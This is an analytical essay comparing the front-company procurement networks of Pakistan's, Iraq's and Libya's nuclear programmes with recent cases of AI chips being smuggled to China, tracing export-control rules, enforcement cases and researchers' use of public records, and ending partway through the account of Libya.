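# Nuclear procurement networks as a precedent for buying AI chips through front companies

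## Why restricted equipment is bought through front companies

An illicit procurement network is a group of companies, agents and shippers that buys goods for a customer the seller or its government would refuse. From the 1970s onward, Pakistan, Iran and Libya used such networks to equip uranium enrichment plants. Enrichment produces reactor fuel and, if carried further, the explosive material for a bomb. In 2025, American prosecutors charged several groups with using much the same arrangements to send AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, to China.

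Both trades depend on front companies, which buy goods under their own names to hide who will really receive them. Traders, brokers and shippers also act as intermediaries between the seller and the real buyer, some of them without knowing it. Writers on AI governance have compared computing power with enriched uranium in general terms. Any similarity between the buying networks themselves has to be established from case records, which are hard to understand without some idea of what the buyers wanted and what legal restrictions they faced.

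### What a centrifuge plant needs

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope, or variant of the element, that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons designers want around 90 per cent. The two isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than one per cent.

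A gas centrifuge sorts uranium isotopes by weight. Operators turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into a thin cylinder, the rotor, which spins at very high speed in a vacuum. The heavier molecules collect near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle very slightly richer in uranium-235. The machine draws off the richer and poorer gas in separate streams.

A single centrifuge enriches uranium gas only slightly, so engineers connect centrifuges by pipes into a cascade, in which each stage further enriches the gas from the stage before. Each centrifuge also handles very little gas, so most stages need many of them side by side. A plant built from early designs needs thousands of centrifuges to produce enough material for a bomb in a year. A government that wants such a plant must find thousands of rotors, bearings and motors, along with pumps, valves, power supplies and the machine tools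 to make whatever it cannot buy.

Very little of the equipment on that list is used only for uranium. Ordinary factories also use vacuum pumps and precision lathes. Maraging steel, a very strong alloy, is used in centrifuge rotors but also in aircraft forgings and transmission shafts, according to exportcontrols.info, a reference site on illicit nuclear trade. Export officials call products with both civilian and weapons uses dual-use items. An inspector usually cannot tell by examining the goods which use the buyer intends. The buyer's identity would reveal it, and the purpose of a front company is to falsify that identity.

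### What an AI chip does

An AI chip does a huge number of simple calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic of AI models. Most of the smuggling cases involve chips from Nvidia, an American company that designs its chips and has them made in Taiwan. Manufacturers then mount several chips, commonly eight, in a server, which is a heavy metal case that also holds ordinary processors, memory and fast network connections. A data centre is a building full of servers, with the power and cooling to run them.

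Large training runs need thousands of chips because a single chip would take far too long. Meta reported that training the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A chip of that generation performed roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in such work, so one chip would have needed about 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,000 chips, which cuts the time to about ten weeks. Leading developers have since gone well beyond that scale.

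Chips, like steel, are dual-use goods. The same server can train a model that helps design weapons or one that recommends videos. The US government says its concern is military use. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses it is meant to prevent. A smuggled server is a finished product that works on arrival, unlike a smuggled centrifuge rotor tube.

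### How an export licence works, and where a buyer can hide

The official who decides whether to approve an export seldom meets the buyer and has to rely mostly on what the buyer and the exporter declare on paper.

The exporter first classifies the item by finding its entry on the government's control list. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that under American rules the need for a licence generally depends on this classification, the destination, the end user and the end use. A false description can therefore prevent any further inquiry. Prosecutors say that ALX Solutions, a small Californian company, labelled controlled chips with the code for low-technology goods that rarely need a licence.

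The next step is the end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the goods and for what. A front company can be named there in place of the real user. According to exportcontrols.info, Anees Wadi, an Iraqi businessman living abroad, set up companies across Europe in the 1980s that could be listed as the end users of a broad range of technology. The chip cases involve cruder versions of this. A Florida company called Janford Realtor, which had no legitimate role in the chip industry, allegedly ordered AI chips and backed the orders with fake contracts naming customers in Malaysia and Thailand.

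An intermediary hides the buyer in a different way, by using its own reputation. A supplier who has dealt with a broker before may accept the broker's account of where the goods are going. When Iraq wanted maraging steel in 1988, a French dealer led its agents to Muzhar Malik, a Pakistani middleman based in Britain, who ordered 106 tonnes from an Austrian steelmaker. Malik had earlier supplied Pakistan's enrichment plant. According to a former senior member of the international team that inspected Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the steelmaker believed this order was for Pakistan too.

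Officials deciding whether to grant a licence compare the names on the application with what they know. In the American system, this includes the Entity List of organisations to which controlled goods may not go without a licence. A newly registered company has no record to find. ALX Solutions was founded twenty days after BIS began to require licences for the chips involved in its case, according to Morrison Foerster. Iraq took the subtler approach of buying into companies that already had good reputations. In July 1987 an Iraqi trading company secretly acquired half of H+H Metalform, a German engineering firm in financial trouble. Later that year the Iraqi network acquired a leading British toolmaker, which it renamed Matrix Churchill. An official who looked up either firm would have found a real manufacturer with customers.

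Buyers can also get around export controls through transshipment, which means sending goods through a third country on the way to their real destination. The papers for the first leg may name a country the exporter can sell to freely, and the second leg starts under another country's law, often with new papers. ALX Solutions allegedly sent its chips through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia and listed the forwarders as the final customers.

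The last step is the end-use check, an official visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. It is the only step at which someone inspects the equipment rather than the paperwork, and ALX Solutions failed such a check in Singapore. But the visit happens after the goods have been exported, and it works best where the host government cooperates. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, are doubtful about checks inside China. They point out that an owner can redirect chips after import and that shell companies can obscure who benefits from them.

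Concealment costs relatively little. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's centrifuge programme, told an Egyptian newspaper in 1999 that offshore companies had bought equipment for the programme at commissions of 15 to 25 per cent of the original price. Iraq's main purchasing company in Britain usually took 5 per cent. Such surcharges will not deter a government that has already decided to build a bomb, so the controls have to work by delaying, refusing and exposing purchases.

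### Treaty rules for nuclear goods, American rules for chips

The law behind nuclear controls starts from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, which commits every member outside the five recognised nuclear powers not to acquire nuclear weapons. It also bars members from supplying those states with equipment made specially for processing nuclear material unless the material comes under international inspection. Iran and Libya joined the treaty, but Pakistan never did, so its enrichment programme broke no treaty promise of this kind. Its purchases could still break the export laws of the countries where it bought equipment.

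The treaty does not specify which goods count. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, keeps two lists that do. The first, published in 1978, covers items made specially for nuclear use. The group added a list of dual-use items only in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought. Neither list has legal force until a member writes it into its own law, so the controls can fail where a national law is weak. Malik's steel needed no export licence because of a loophole in Austrian law at the time, and neither Malik nor the steelmaker was prosecuted, although they appear to have described the cargo as "tool steel". The UN Security Council has sometimes added sanctions that bind every country. In December 2006, for example, it ordered states to stop supplying Iran's enrichment programme.

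Chip controls are mainly U.S. law and are not based on a treaty. They apply abroad because the United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. They are also recent and have changed a lot.

BIS introduced the first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. A year later it tightened them and extended them to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and published guidance on the warning signs of diversion, which means moving goods from a declared buyer or place to a forbidden one.

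Then, on 8 December 2025, President Trump said that the United States would allow sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind the newest, to approved customers in China. BIS put the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. Officials now judge applications case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse them. Tang and Tran list the conditions: total shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users, the seller must identify downstream users, and the chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff. Some researchers estimate that China could buy just under a million chips on these terms.

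The chips were slow to arrive even after they were licensed. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July, and James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first chips arrived in August. The delay now came from Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. By November, some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, and Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

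Details of the licence requests behind those sales became public on 19 November. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, of which BIS approved more than 879,000. The committee also alleges that some of Nvidia's applications relied on companies that may be smuggling fronts. If that is right, buyers can use front companies to get chips through licensed sales too, so a lawful channel does not eliminate them.

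A stricter rule took effect on the same day. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, five countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security describes as carrying a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also restricts renting computing power from data centres abroad to Chinese companies, and it formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

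In early December 2026, H200 sales to China can still be approved case by case. Congressional leaders have agreed to add a measure to the annual defence bill that would bar sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The measure is not yet law. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) notes that American rules do not stop a seller from supplying AI chips to a Chinese firm inside the United States.

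This history somewhat weakens the nuclear comparison. Libya had no prospect of getting a licence for a centrifuge plant within a year, whereas a Chinese company that faced near-certain refusal for H200s in November 2025 could apply with some hope two months later. Demand for front companies changes with the rules, and Tang and Tran expect it to shift between channels as well. If renting computing power becomes harder, firms may go back to buying hardware, which would put more pressure on smuggling routes. The Chinese state also may not back each order as Pakistan's government backed Khan's, since Beijing has been limiting imports that Washington allows.

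### Five questions for each case

The cases can be compared by asking, for each one, who ordered the goods, who bought them, what got through, what first exposed the network, and what the authorities stopped.

exportcontrols.info documents Iraq's procurement network of the 1980s in unusual detail. State establishments in Baghdad placed orders through Wadi's companies and European firms that Iraq secretly owned, all of which said they dealt in civilian goods. One front company supplied 75 items for two enrichment projects at a cost of about £1.25 million. Between 1987 and August 1990, the wider network arranged hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment and factories for Iraq's military industry.

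Iraq's purchases were exposed late and partly by luck. A senior official at Matrix Churchill was informing British intelligence while the purchases went on, but Iraq's stake in H+H Metalform stayed hidden until German prosecutors found it by chance in the early 1990s. Much of the rest is known only because Iraq lost a war and had to declare its purchases to inspectors. There has been no comparable disclosure from the chip buyers, and the cases against them rest largely on what prosecutors allege.

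In 1989 the British government refused to help pay for a factory in Northern Ireland after learning that Iraq's procurement network was a shareholder. The factory could make carbon fibre, which can be used in missiles. The network gave up and sold its share at a considerable profit.

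## Pakistan's purchases for its own nuclear programme

Pakistan's buying network grew out of the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan's knowledge of European suppliers. Khan studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, and in May 1972 he joined a Dutch laboratory that worked for Urenco, the European uranium enrichment consortium. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that he visited Urenco's Dutch plant within a week of starting, without official clearance but with his employers' consent. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Late that year he had sixteen days of unsupervised access to the designs of two German centrifuges so that he could translate them for Urenco's Dutch partner.

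Pakistan began buying centrifuge equipment in August 1975, when S.A. Butt, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company about inverters, the power supplies that control centrifuge motors. Khan left suddenly for Pakistan that December, taking copied centrifuge drawings and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. The contacts may have been almost as useful as the drawings, since these companies already knew how to make what a centrifuge needs. In July 1976 Bhutto gave Khan control of the whole enrichment programme.

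The Dutch authorities had watched Khan from early on. His colleague Frits Veerman reported him and afterwards lost his job, according to *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an appeal for Veerman's rehabilitation by the SP, a Dutch political party. Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister in 1975, later told Dutch radio that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him and learn more, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. Laufer also says that American officials twice talked the Dutch out of arresting Khan, but dates this to the late 1970s and early 1980s. A Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence in 1983, but the verdict was overturned on appeal two years later because he had not been properly summoned. Whichever dates are right, governments were first warned before Pakistan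 made most of its purchases.

### Parts instead of centrifuges

Pakistan bought centrifuge parts and materials separately rather than finished machines. Khan's organisation could assemble the centrifuges at Kahuta, the site of the enrichment plant, because Khan had the drawings. The Dutch government told its parliament that 6,500 tubes of a special hard steel had gone from the Netherlands to Pakistan, according to *The Khan Affair* (U.S. Embassy in The Hague, 1980). Muzhar Malik, the middleman who later found steel for Iraq, supplied Kahuta with at least 57 tonnes of maraging steel, according to exportcontrols.info.

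Buying this way made the purpose of each order hard to recognise, because a firm that sold tubes saw only the order for tubes. British officials called the buying "piecemeal" in a paper summarised in the U.S. State Department's *UK Approach to Supplier Governments on Pakistan* (1978). Dutch officials told the U.S. Embassy in The Hague that policing Dutch firms that dealt in sensitive goods was fairly easy because there were so few of them, but admitted that there were grey areas.

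Pakistan also looked for machinery to make its own parts. Norway, for example, refused it equipment for manufacturing zirconium, a metal used in reactor fuel. Such machinery appeals to a buyer under embargo because one delivery can replace many later ones, but it needs skilled operators, and American officials believed Pakistan was badly short of them.

In the 1999 newspaper interview in which he gave the front companies' commissions, Khan said that the centrifuge programme had depended mainly on offshore companies, including some in Japan and Singapore. He had no obvious reason to invent this, but he named no companies and gave no dates, so his account cannot establish how much of the equipment came this way.

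### Inverters from Britain, 1976 to 1980

Many industries use inverters, which control a motor's speed by supplying alternating current at a chosen frequency. In 1976 the British government learnt that Pakistan wanted to buy inverters from Emerson Electric Industrial Controls in Swindon for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. Officials suspected that the inverters were really for a centrifuge plant, but they found no way under British law to prevent the sale and did not try to restrain it. The British embassy in Washington admitted this in a March 1978 note, which Locke (1978) forwarded to State Department colleagues in *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*.

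The embassy sent the note because Emerson had received a second Pakistani enquiry, and this time London thought it could change its regulations before the goods left. The embassy asked whether American rules covered inverters. Locke replied on 28 March that they might fall within the spirit of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, if not the letter, and that Washington had no information about any Pakistani work on centrifuges. By Laufer's account, Kahuta first enriched uranium on 4 April.

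Both orders appear to have involved intermediaries. The Labour MP Frank Allaun asked ministers about inverters that TEAM, a German company, had bought for Pakistan, according to Hansard, the official record of parliament (*HC Deb 21 July 1978*). The later contract went through Weargate, a company in Swansea. A minister eventually confirmed that Weargate made nothing itself (*HC Deb 27 June 1979*).

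Allaun's questions made the sales public, but the government still had no law to apply. The trade secretary answered that Emerson would have needed a licence only if its goods had been on the control list (Hansard, *HC Deb 26 July 1978*). *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), an archive's summary of part of the Foreign Office file, describes a press report from that summer or autumn. The report said that the second contract was for twelve large inverters, worth £1.25 million in total, and that Emerson refused to give it up.

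Some officials doubted that a ban was worthwhile. One letter, summarised in *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023), objected that inverters had many ordinary uses and that several countries made them, so a refusal might only delay Pakistan. *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) contains the more specific objection that Pakistan already owned similar inverters from the earlier contract, had engineers trained to repair them, and knew enough about the design to have an ordinary electronics firm make more. *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023) records that the Foreign Office accepted much of this but still wanted the order stopped, because delay might be the best result available.

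Britain began requiring licences for such inverters on 9 November 1978. Accounts differ on how much of the second order had already shipped. Allaun said in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979* that Emerson had shipped a third of it and that the rest was finished and still in the factory. The minister who answered neither confirmed nor denied this. In an earlier reply, summarised in *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023), the government said that a shipment in August 1978 had been an ordinary industrial power supply unrelated to the contract.

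The British government also asked other supplier governments to control inverter exports. In December the CIA warned that such efforts had not been enough and that Pakistan might obtain the main parts it still lacked. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* concludes from the declassified papers that the British move was "too little, too late". That seems fair for the first order. Officials had suspected the purpose of the goods for two years before they had a rule that let them act, so ignorance does not explain the failure.

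The ban changed how the seller behaved. In 1980 Emerson itself told the Department of Energy about a possible new order for Pakistan, according to *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023). The company mentioned its losses on the Weargate contract and was willing to fill the new order, but it asked the department first.

### Multinational Inc. and the aluminium tubes, 1985

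West Germany was slower to act than Britain. When the United States raised Pakistan's purchases in November 1978, a West German diplomat replied that his country's controls were more than adequate, although Pakistan had already bought a lot there.

In 1985, Pakistani agents in West Germany were trying to obtain aluminium tubes suitable for centrifuges. On 19 September, the U.S. State Department sent its embassy in Bonn a telegram about this for German officials. *Export of Uranium Enrichment equipment to Pakistan* (1985) concerned a Pakistani firm called Multinational Inc., which American officials believed was a procurement agent for Khan's laboratory. An archivist's note dates that belief to "Fall 1986", but both surviving telegrams are from 1985. The warning probably originated in intelligence, as most American warnings of this kind did.

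The reply came in two months. The German foreign ministry had found that the tubes had not left the country, and German firms now knew they needed an export licence, according to the U.S. Embassy in Bonn's *Export of Uranium Enrichment to Pakistan* (1985). By this account, the warning came before any tubes were delivered and appears to have succeeded.

But Multinational Inc. stayed in business and turned up again in the case of Arshed Pervez. American agents arrested Pervez in July 1987 after he tried to buy maraging steel and beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons, and to bribe a customs official for the export licence. The list of trial exhibits in the Wilson Center's archive includes a letter about the steel from Multinational's general manager, addressed "To Whom It May Concern". Pervez's associate Inam ul-Haq slipped out of the United States just before the arrest. The National Security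 Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) notes journalists' allegations that State Department officials had warned Pakistan. It also prints a record in which an American under secretary told Pakistan's president that Washington had alerted his government to "an issue" before the arrest. The exact contents of the alerts are still unknown.

A court convicted Pervez. American law also called for ending aid to governments whose agents illegally bought nuclear goods in the United States, but President Reagan declined to apply it because Pakistan was helping to arm the Afghan resistance to the Soviet Union. So investigators could catch a buyer without the government behind him facing much of a penalty.

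### Asher Karni and the electrical switches, 2003 to 2005

Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons by 2003, but its buyers still needed foreign equipment. That June, Humayun Khan, who ran a trading company in Islamabad, asked Asher Karni, an Israeli electronics dealer in Cape Town, to find triggered spark gaps for a Pakistani customer. Hospitals use these very fast electrical switches in machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also detonate nuclear weapons. An American exporter could send them to South Africa without a licence but needed one to send them to Pakistan.

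Karni had already obtained one controlled oscilloscope, an instrument that can help in testing nuclear weapons, for Humayun Khan. In March 2003 he ordered it for delivery to Cape Town, then sent it on to Pakistan. Two more followed by the same route in August. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tale of oscilloscopes ... and proliferation risks* reports that the New York firm that sold him the first one balked at selling 36 more after he told it to keep quiet about the end user.

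The switches came from PerkinElmer, a manufacturer in Massachusetts. Its French sales representative told Karni that he would have to certify that the switches would stay in South Africa and not be used for nuclear purposes. Karni at first declined to go ahead, but after Humayun Khan pressed him, he turned to a broker in New Jersey for 200 switches.

In July 2003 an anonymous source told American agents about the order, including the broker's location and the planned route. The U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators* (2005) describes what followed. The agents went to PerkinElmer, which agreed to disable the switches before handing them over. In October they tracked the first 66 switches from the United States to Cape Town, then through the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan. On 11 December American agents searched the broker's office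 while South African police searched Karni's and seized his emails. Agents arrested Karni when he flew into Denver on New Year's Day.

Karni pleaded guilty and cooperated, and in August 2005 a judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison, though sentencing guidelines had suggested at least 87. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Pakistani Businessman Indicted for Trafficking in Nuclear Detonators and Testing Equipment* (2005) announced that a grand jury had charged Humayun Khan. Neither announcement identified the final user of the switches, so the link to Pakistan's weapons programme is inferred from the type of goods.

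Karni's paperwork had not exposed him. The informant's details allowed agents to let a disabled shipment go through and trace its route, which they would not have learned by seizing it immediately. The method also required a manufacturer that could disable its product without the buyer noticing, and the help of police in a second country.

### Business World and other private traders

Small private companies have handled much of Pakistan's known buying since then. Nadeem Akhtar, a Pakistani living in Maryland, used his own computer company as a front from 2005 to 2010 to buy radiation detectors, resins for purifying reactor coolant and other goods. The Washington Times (2012) reported that a judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

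A grand jury indicted five men connected with Business World, a front company in Rawalpindi, in October 2019, and a court unsealed the indictment in January 2020. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Men Indicted for Operating an International Procurement Network*, the men arranged 38 exports from 29 American companies between September 2014 and October 2019. The customers were the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and the Advanced Engineering Research Organization, which works on missiles and drones. Both were on the Entity List. The defendants lived in Pakistan, Canada, Hong Kong and Britain. They allegedly named their front companies as the buyers, the end users and the source of payment.

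None of the 29 suppliers is accused of knowing about the network. This is easy to believe because, if each shipment came from one company, at least 20 of the 29 sold to the network only once. A supplier could have compared each order with its earlier ones and found no pattern. When the court unsealed the charges, the authorities had not caught any of the five defendants, and the allegations had not been tested at trial.

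Newer charges suggest that such companies can operate for many years. In March 2025 American officers arrested Mohammad Jawaid Aziz, also known as Siddiqui, at the Canadian border. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that his Canadian company bought American goods for Pakistan's nuclear, missile and drone programmes from as early as 2003 until 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 26 Entities to the Entity List* (October 2024) named sixteen more organisations in Pakistan, nine of them as front companies and procurement agents.

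### How researchers traced a network through public records

*Sidestepping Sanctions*, a study by the Wisconsin Project, an American non-proliferation group, gives the clearest account of what happens after such a listing. It follows one network up to June 2023. In March 2020 the Commerce Department listed Pegasus, a trading company in the United Arab Emirates, and NESTACC, a consultancy in Islamabad, without saying that the two were connected. The researchers found that Pegasus had been sending NESTACC large amounts of dual-use goods since at least 2014.

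Two months after the listing, a company called Odyssey obtained a licence in the Emirates. It soon took over as supplier, and a company called Genesis replaced NESTACC in Pakistan. Odyssey sent Genesis more than 80 shipments from April 2021 onwards. The Commerce Department listed Odyssey in February 2022. Another new company, Taantu, registered the next month and made over 40 deliveries to Genesis in the second half of that year, while Odyssey made three.

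No single record exposed this chain. The Wisconsin Project combined several kinds, nearly all of them created for ordinary commercial reasons.

| Record | What it established |
|---|---|
| Pakistani import manifests, available through trade-data companies | Who shipped to whom, and when one supplier replaced another |
| The Emirates' company register and other corporate records | The dates on which Odyssey and Taantu were founded; the manager of Pegasus was also a shareholder in Odyssey |
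| Registrations of website addresses | NESTACC's owner had set up its site with an email address linked to Pegasus; Taantu's site shared a Pakistani server address with three other companies in the network |
| Bidding papers from a Pakistani state oil company | Pegasus had named NESTACC and its owner as its local agents in 2018 |
| Chamber of commerce listings | The same man was an executive of NESTACC and Genesis, which had offices in one building |

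Pakistan's import manifests are the most important evidence because they are the only records that show goods moving. The other records connect people and addresses, and a researcher could not have reconstructed the trade from those alone. The manifests do not show where the goods went after they reached the importer. NESTACC and Pegasus had done business with the atomic energy commission and Khan's old laboratory, but the researchers write only that some of the goods may have ended up with such customers.

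On this evidence, listing a company hindered procurement only modestly. Pegasus went on supplying NESTACC for more than a year after both were listed, and the people involved could replace a blocked company within weeks. The Wisconsin Project therefore recommends that officials target the individuals as well as their companies. That would make it harder for them to start again under a new name, though a network can also recruit new people.

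### Did the controls fail?

Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s and tested its bombs in May 1998, so the controls failed if their purpose was to keep it from getting the bomb. But by late 1978 the British and American officials who ran the campaign mostly hoped to slow the programme and make it more expensive. Pakistan's eventual success therefore does not settle whether the campaign achieved anything.

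The main evidence for delay is an American memorandum from August 1981, *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan* (Williamson, 1981). Williamson counts some 300 approaches to foreign governments in three years and estimates that the resulting difficulties had set enrichment back by about two years. Williamson worked for the arms control agency that had initiated nearly all of those approaches, so the agency was assessing its own work, and the memorandum doesn't show how the two-year figure was calculated. In the memorandum's favour, Williamson admits that controls had not seriously hindered the plant that turned uranium into gas for the centrifuges, and that the delay to plutonium production was harder to assess and probably shorter.

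The individual refusals are better evidence than the total. France stopped 9,000 of 10,000 bellows, a centrifuge part, after American warnings in early 1979. Switzerland seized about 500 rotors, the first instalment of an order for 6,500. Neither shipment arrived when Pakistan wanted it, but it is much less clear how long Pakistan took to replace the parts. A delay in enrichment would also not have delayed the bomb if the rest of the programme was already further behind.

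There is less evidence on cost. Williamson writes that Pakistan responded to the controls by using front organisations at home and in Europe, Canada and the Middle East, and that this substantially raised the price of critical parts, but gives no figures. The only figures are the commissions that Khan quoted in 1999.

People often cite a country's ability to make its own parts as proof that export controls were futile. British officials argued this when they expected Pakistan to build its own inverters, but American officials wanted to force Pakistan to make parts itself, because this would tie up engineers and managers it could not spare. Both could be right, since a country that has to make its own parts loses time at first but may end up with an industry. Khan later ordered twice as many components as Pakistan needed and began selling to other governments, a harm that nobody had taken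 into account in 1981.

The record is also weaker evidence of the limits of export controls than it seems, because governments often chose not to use them. In *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia*, Craig (2014) finds that Britain frequently put trade ahead of non-proliferation in these years, and that disputes within the American government weakened American policy. Britain had no export control on inverters when the first order went through. The United States continued aid to Pakistan in 1987 even though it had a convicted buyer in custody and evidence that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 per cent.

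A delay of a year or two therefore seems plausible but unproven, and there is no good evidence that the controls could have stopped a government as committed as Pakistan's. The controls still mattered after Pakistan had the bomb. In 2022 a judge sentenced Obaidullah Syed, a Chicago technology executive, to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export computer equipment to a Pakistani nuclear research agency without a licence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chicago Tech Executive Sentenced to a Year in Federal Prison*. More than four decades after Khan came home with his list of suppliers, Pakistan's own industry still did not supply all the equipment its nuclear establishment wanted.

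## The Khan network's sale of a centrifuge plant to Libya

From the late 1980s, some of the firms and brokers who had equipped Pakistan's enrichment plant sold the same goods to other governments. By then Khan had a working centrifuge design, surplus machines and more than ten years of dealings with suppliers. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, describe how the network gradually moved from importing to exporting, which made money for Khan and brought his foreign collaborators new business. The BBC correspondent Gordon Corera (2006), in *Shopping for Bombs*, thinks the collaborators may have taken the lead. In his account, European businessmen largely drove the first known sale, to Iran in 1987, and Khan received less than a quarter of the proceeds.

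Corera also doubts that greed was Khan's main motive, since Khan could have grown rich on kickbacks from Pakistan's own programme. He thinks Khan resented a system in which a few states kept the bomb and forbade it to others.

### Libya's order

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), reconstructed Libya's dealings with Khan in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official in January 1984, but Libya decided it lacked the skilled people and industry to use it. A second round of talks led to a deal in 1991. Libya received some drawings and components but no complete centrifuge, and its officials felt they had overpaid. A UN embargo then held up the rest, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai.

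Libya returned to the network in 1995. This time it wanted everything needed to enrich uranium, including training and the tools to make spare parts. Unlike Pakistan, Libya had few engineers who could turn parts into a working plant, so the network sold that expertise as well as equipment.

In September 2000 Libya received two test centrifuges of the newer of Pakistan's two main designs. It then ordered 5,000 more and later raised the order to 10,000, along with the pipes, vacuum equipment, power supplies and gas-handling systems to connect them. Albright and Hinderstein count roughly a hundred different components in each machine, or about a million parts in total. They estimate that Libya might have assembled the plant in four or five years, and that it could then have produced enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year.

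The price Libya paid is uncertain. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, recalled telling the Libyans that they had paid Khan $100 million and hearing that they thought the price was $200 million. *AQ Khan Redux*, a 2023 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, repeats the story as an example of what a seller can charge in an illegal market.

### Who made and moved the parts

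Khan provided the designs and sample machines and brought in people he had known for years. His main organiser was Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman who ran a family computer company in Dubai and had met Khan while selling air conditioning to Khan's laboratory. The Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) is based on Tahir's account of the Libyan deal, which he gave under questioning in Malaysia. Tahir described a loose group of middlemen with no fixed hierarchy, some of whom had known Khan since his time in the Netherlands.

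Three of the middlemen came from one Swiss family. According to the police, the engineer Friedrich Tinner had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. He got several European companies to make centrifuge components and arranged their shipment to Libya through Dubai. His son Marco owned a company that supplied machine tools, and his other son, Urs, supervised production at a factory in Malaysia.

The factory belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a subsidiary of a Malaysian oil-services group. It had about 30 permanent staff and normally made parts for vehicles and other machinery. Tahir had first planned to have the parts made in Turkey, but in 2001 he offered SCOPE a contract worth about 13 million ringgit, then about $3.4 million. Urs Tinner joined as a technical consultant in April 2002. SCOPE sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003.

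SCOPE is the best-known part of the network, but Albright and Hinderstein estimate that it made only 15 per cent of the components meant for Libya, all of them non-rotating. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors, power supplies and magnets from imported parts. In South Africa, Tradefin built the equipment to feed uranium gas into the centrifuges and withdraw it. A single component could pass through several countries. For example, the housing for the centrifuge motor was made in Switzerland from metal bought through Singapore, then went to Turkey to have the motor fitted.

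Most of these goods went to Dubai under false end-user statements, and people working for the network repacked them there for Libya. The IAEA lists thirteen countries as sources of components and equipment, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and Spain. The network also supplied a machine shop so that Libya could replace broken parts and make any that the network failed to deliver. Most of the shop's equipment came from or through Spain and Italy.

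Pakistan's buyers had mostly looked for companies that already made what they needed. For Libya, the network set up much of the manufacturing itself, some of it in countries with weak export controls. Malaysian police acknowledged that their country's nuclear licensing law did not cover the parts SCOPE made.

### Who knew what the parts were for

Malaysian police concluded that Tahir and Urs Tinner had deceived SCOPE, whose staff thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Whenever a component was finished, Tinner took back his drawings, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and erased the copies on the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

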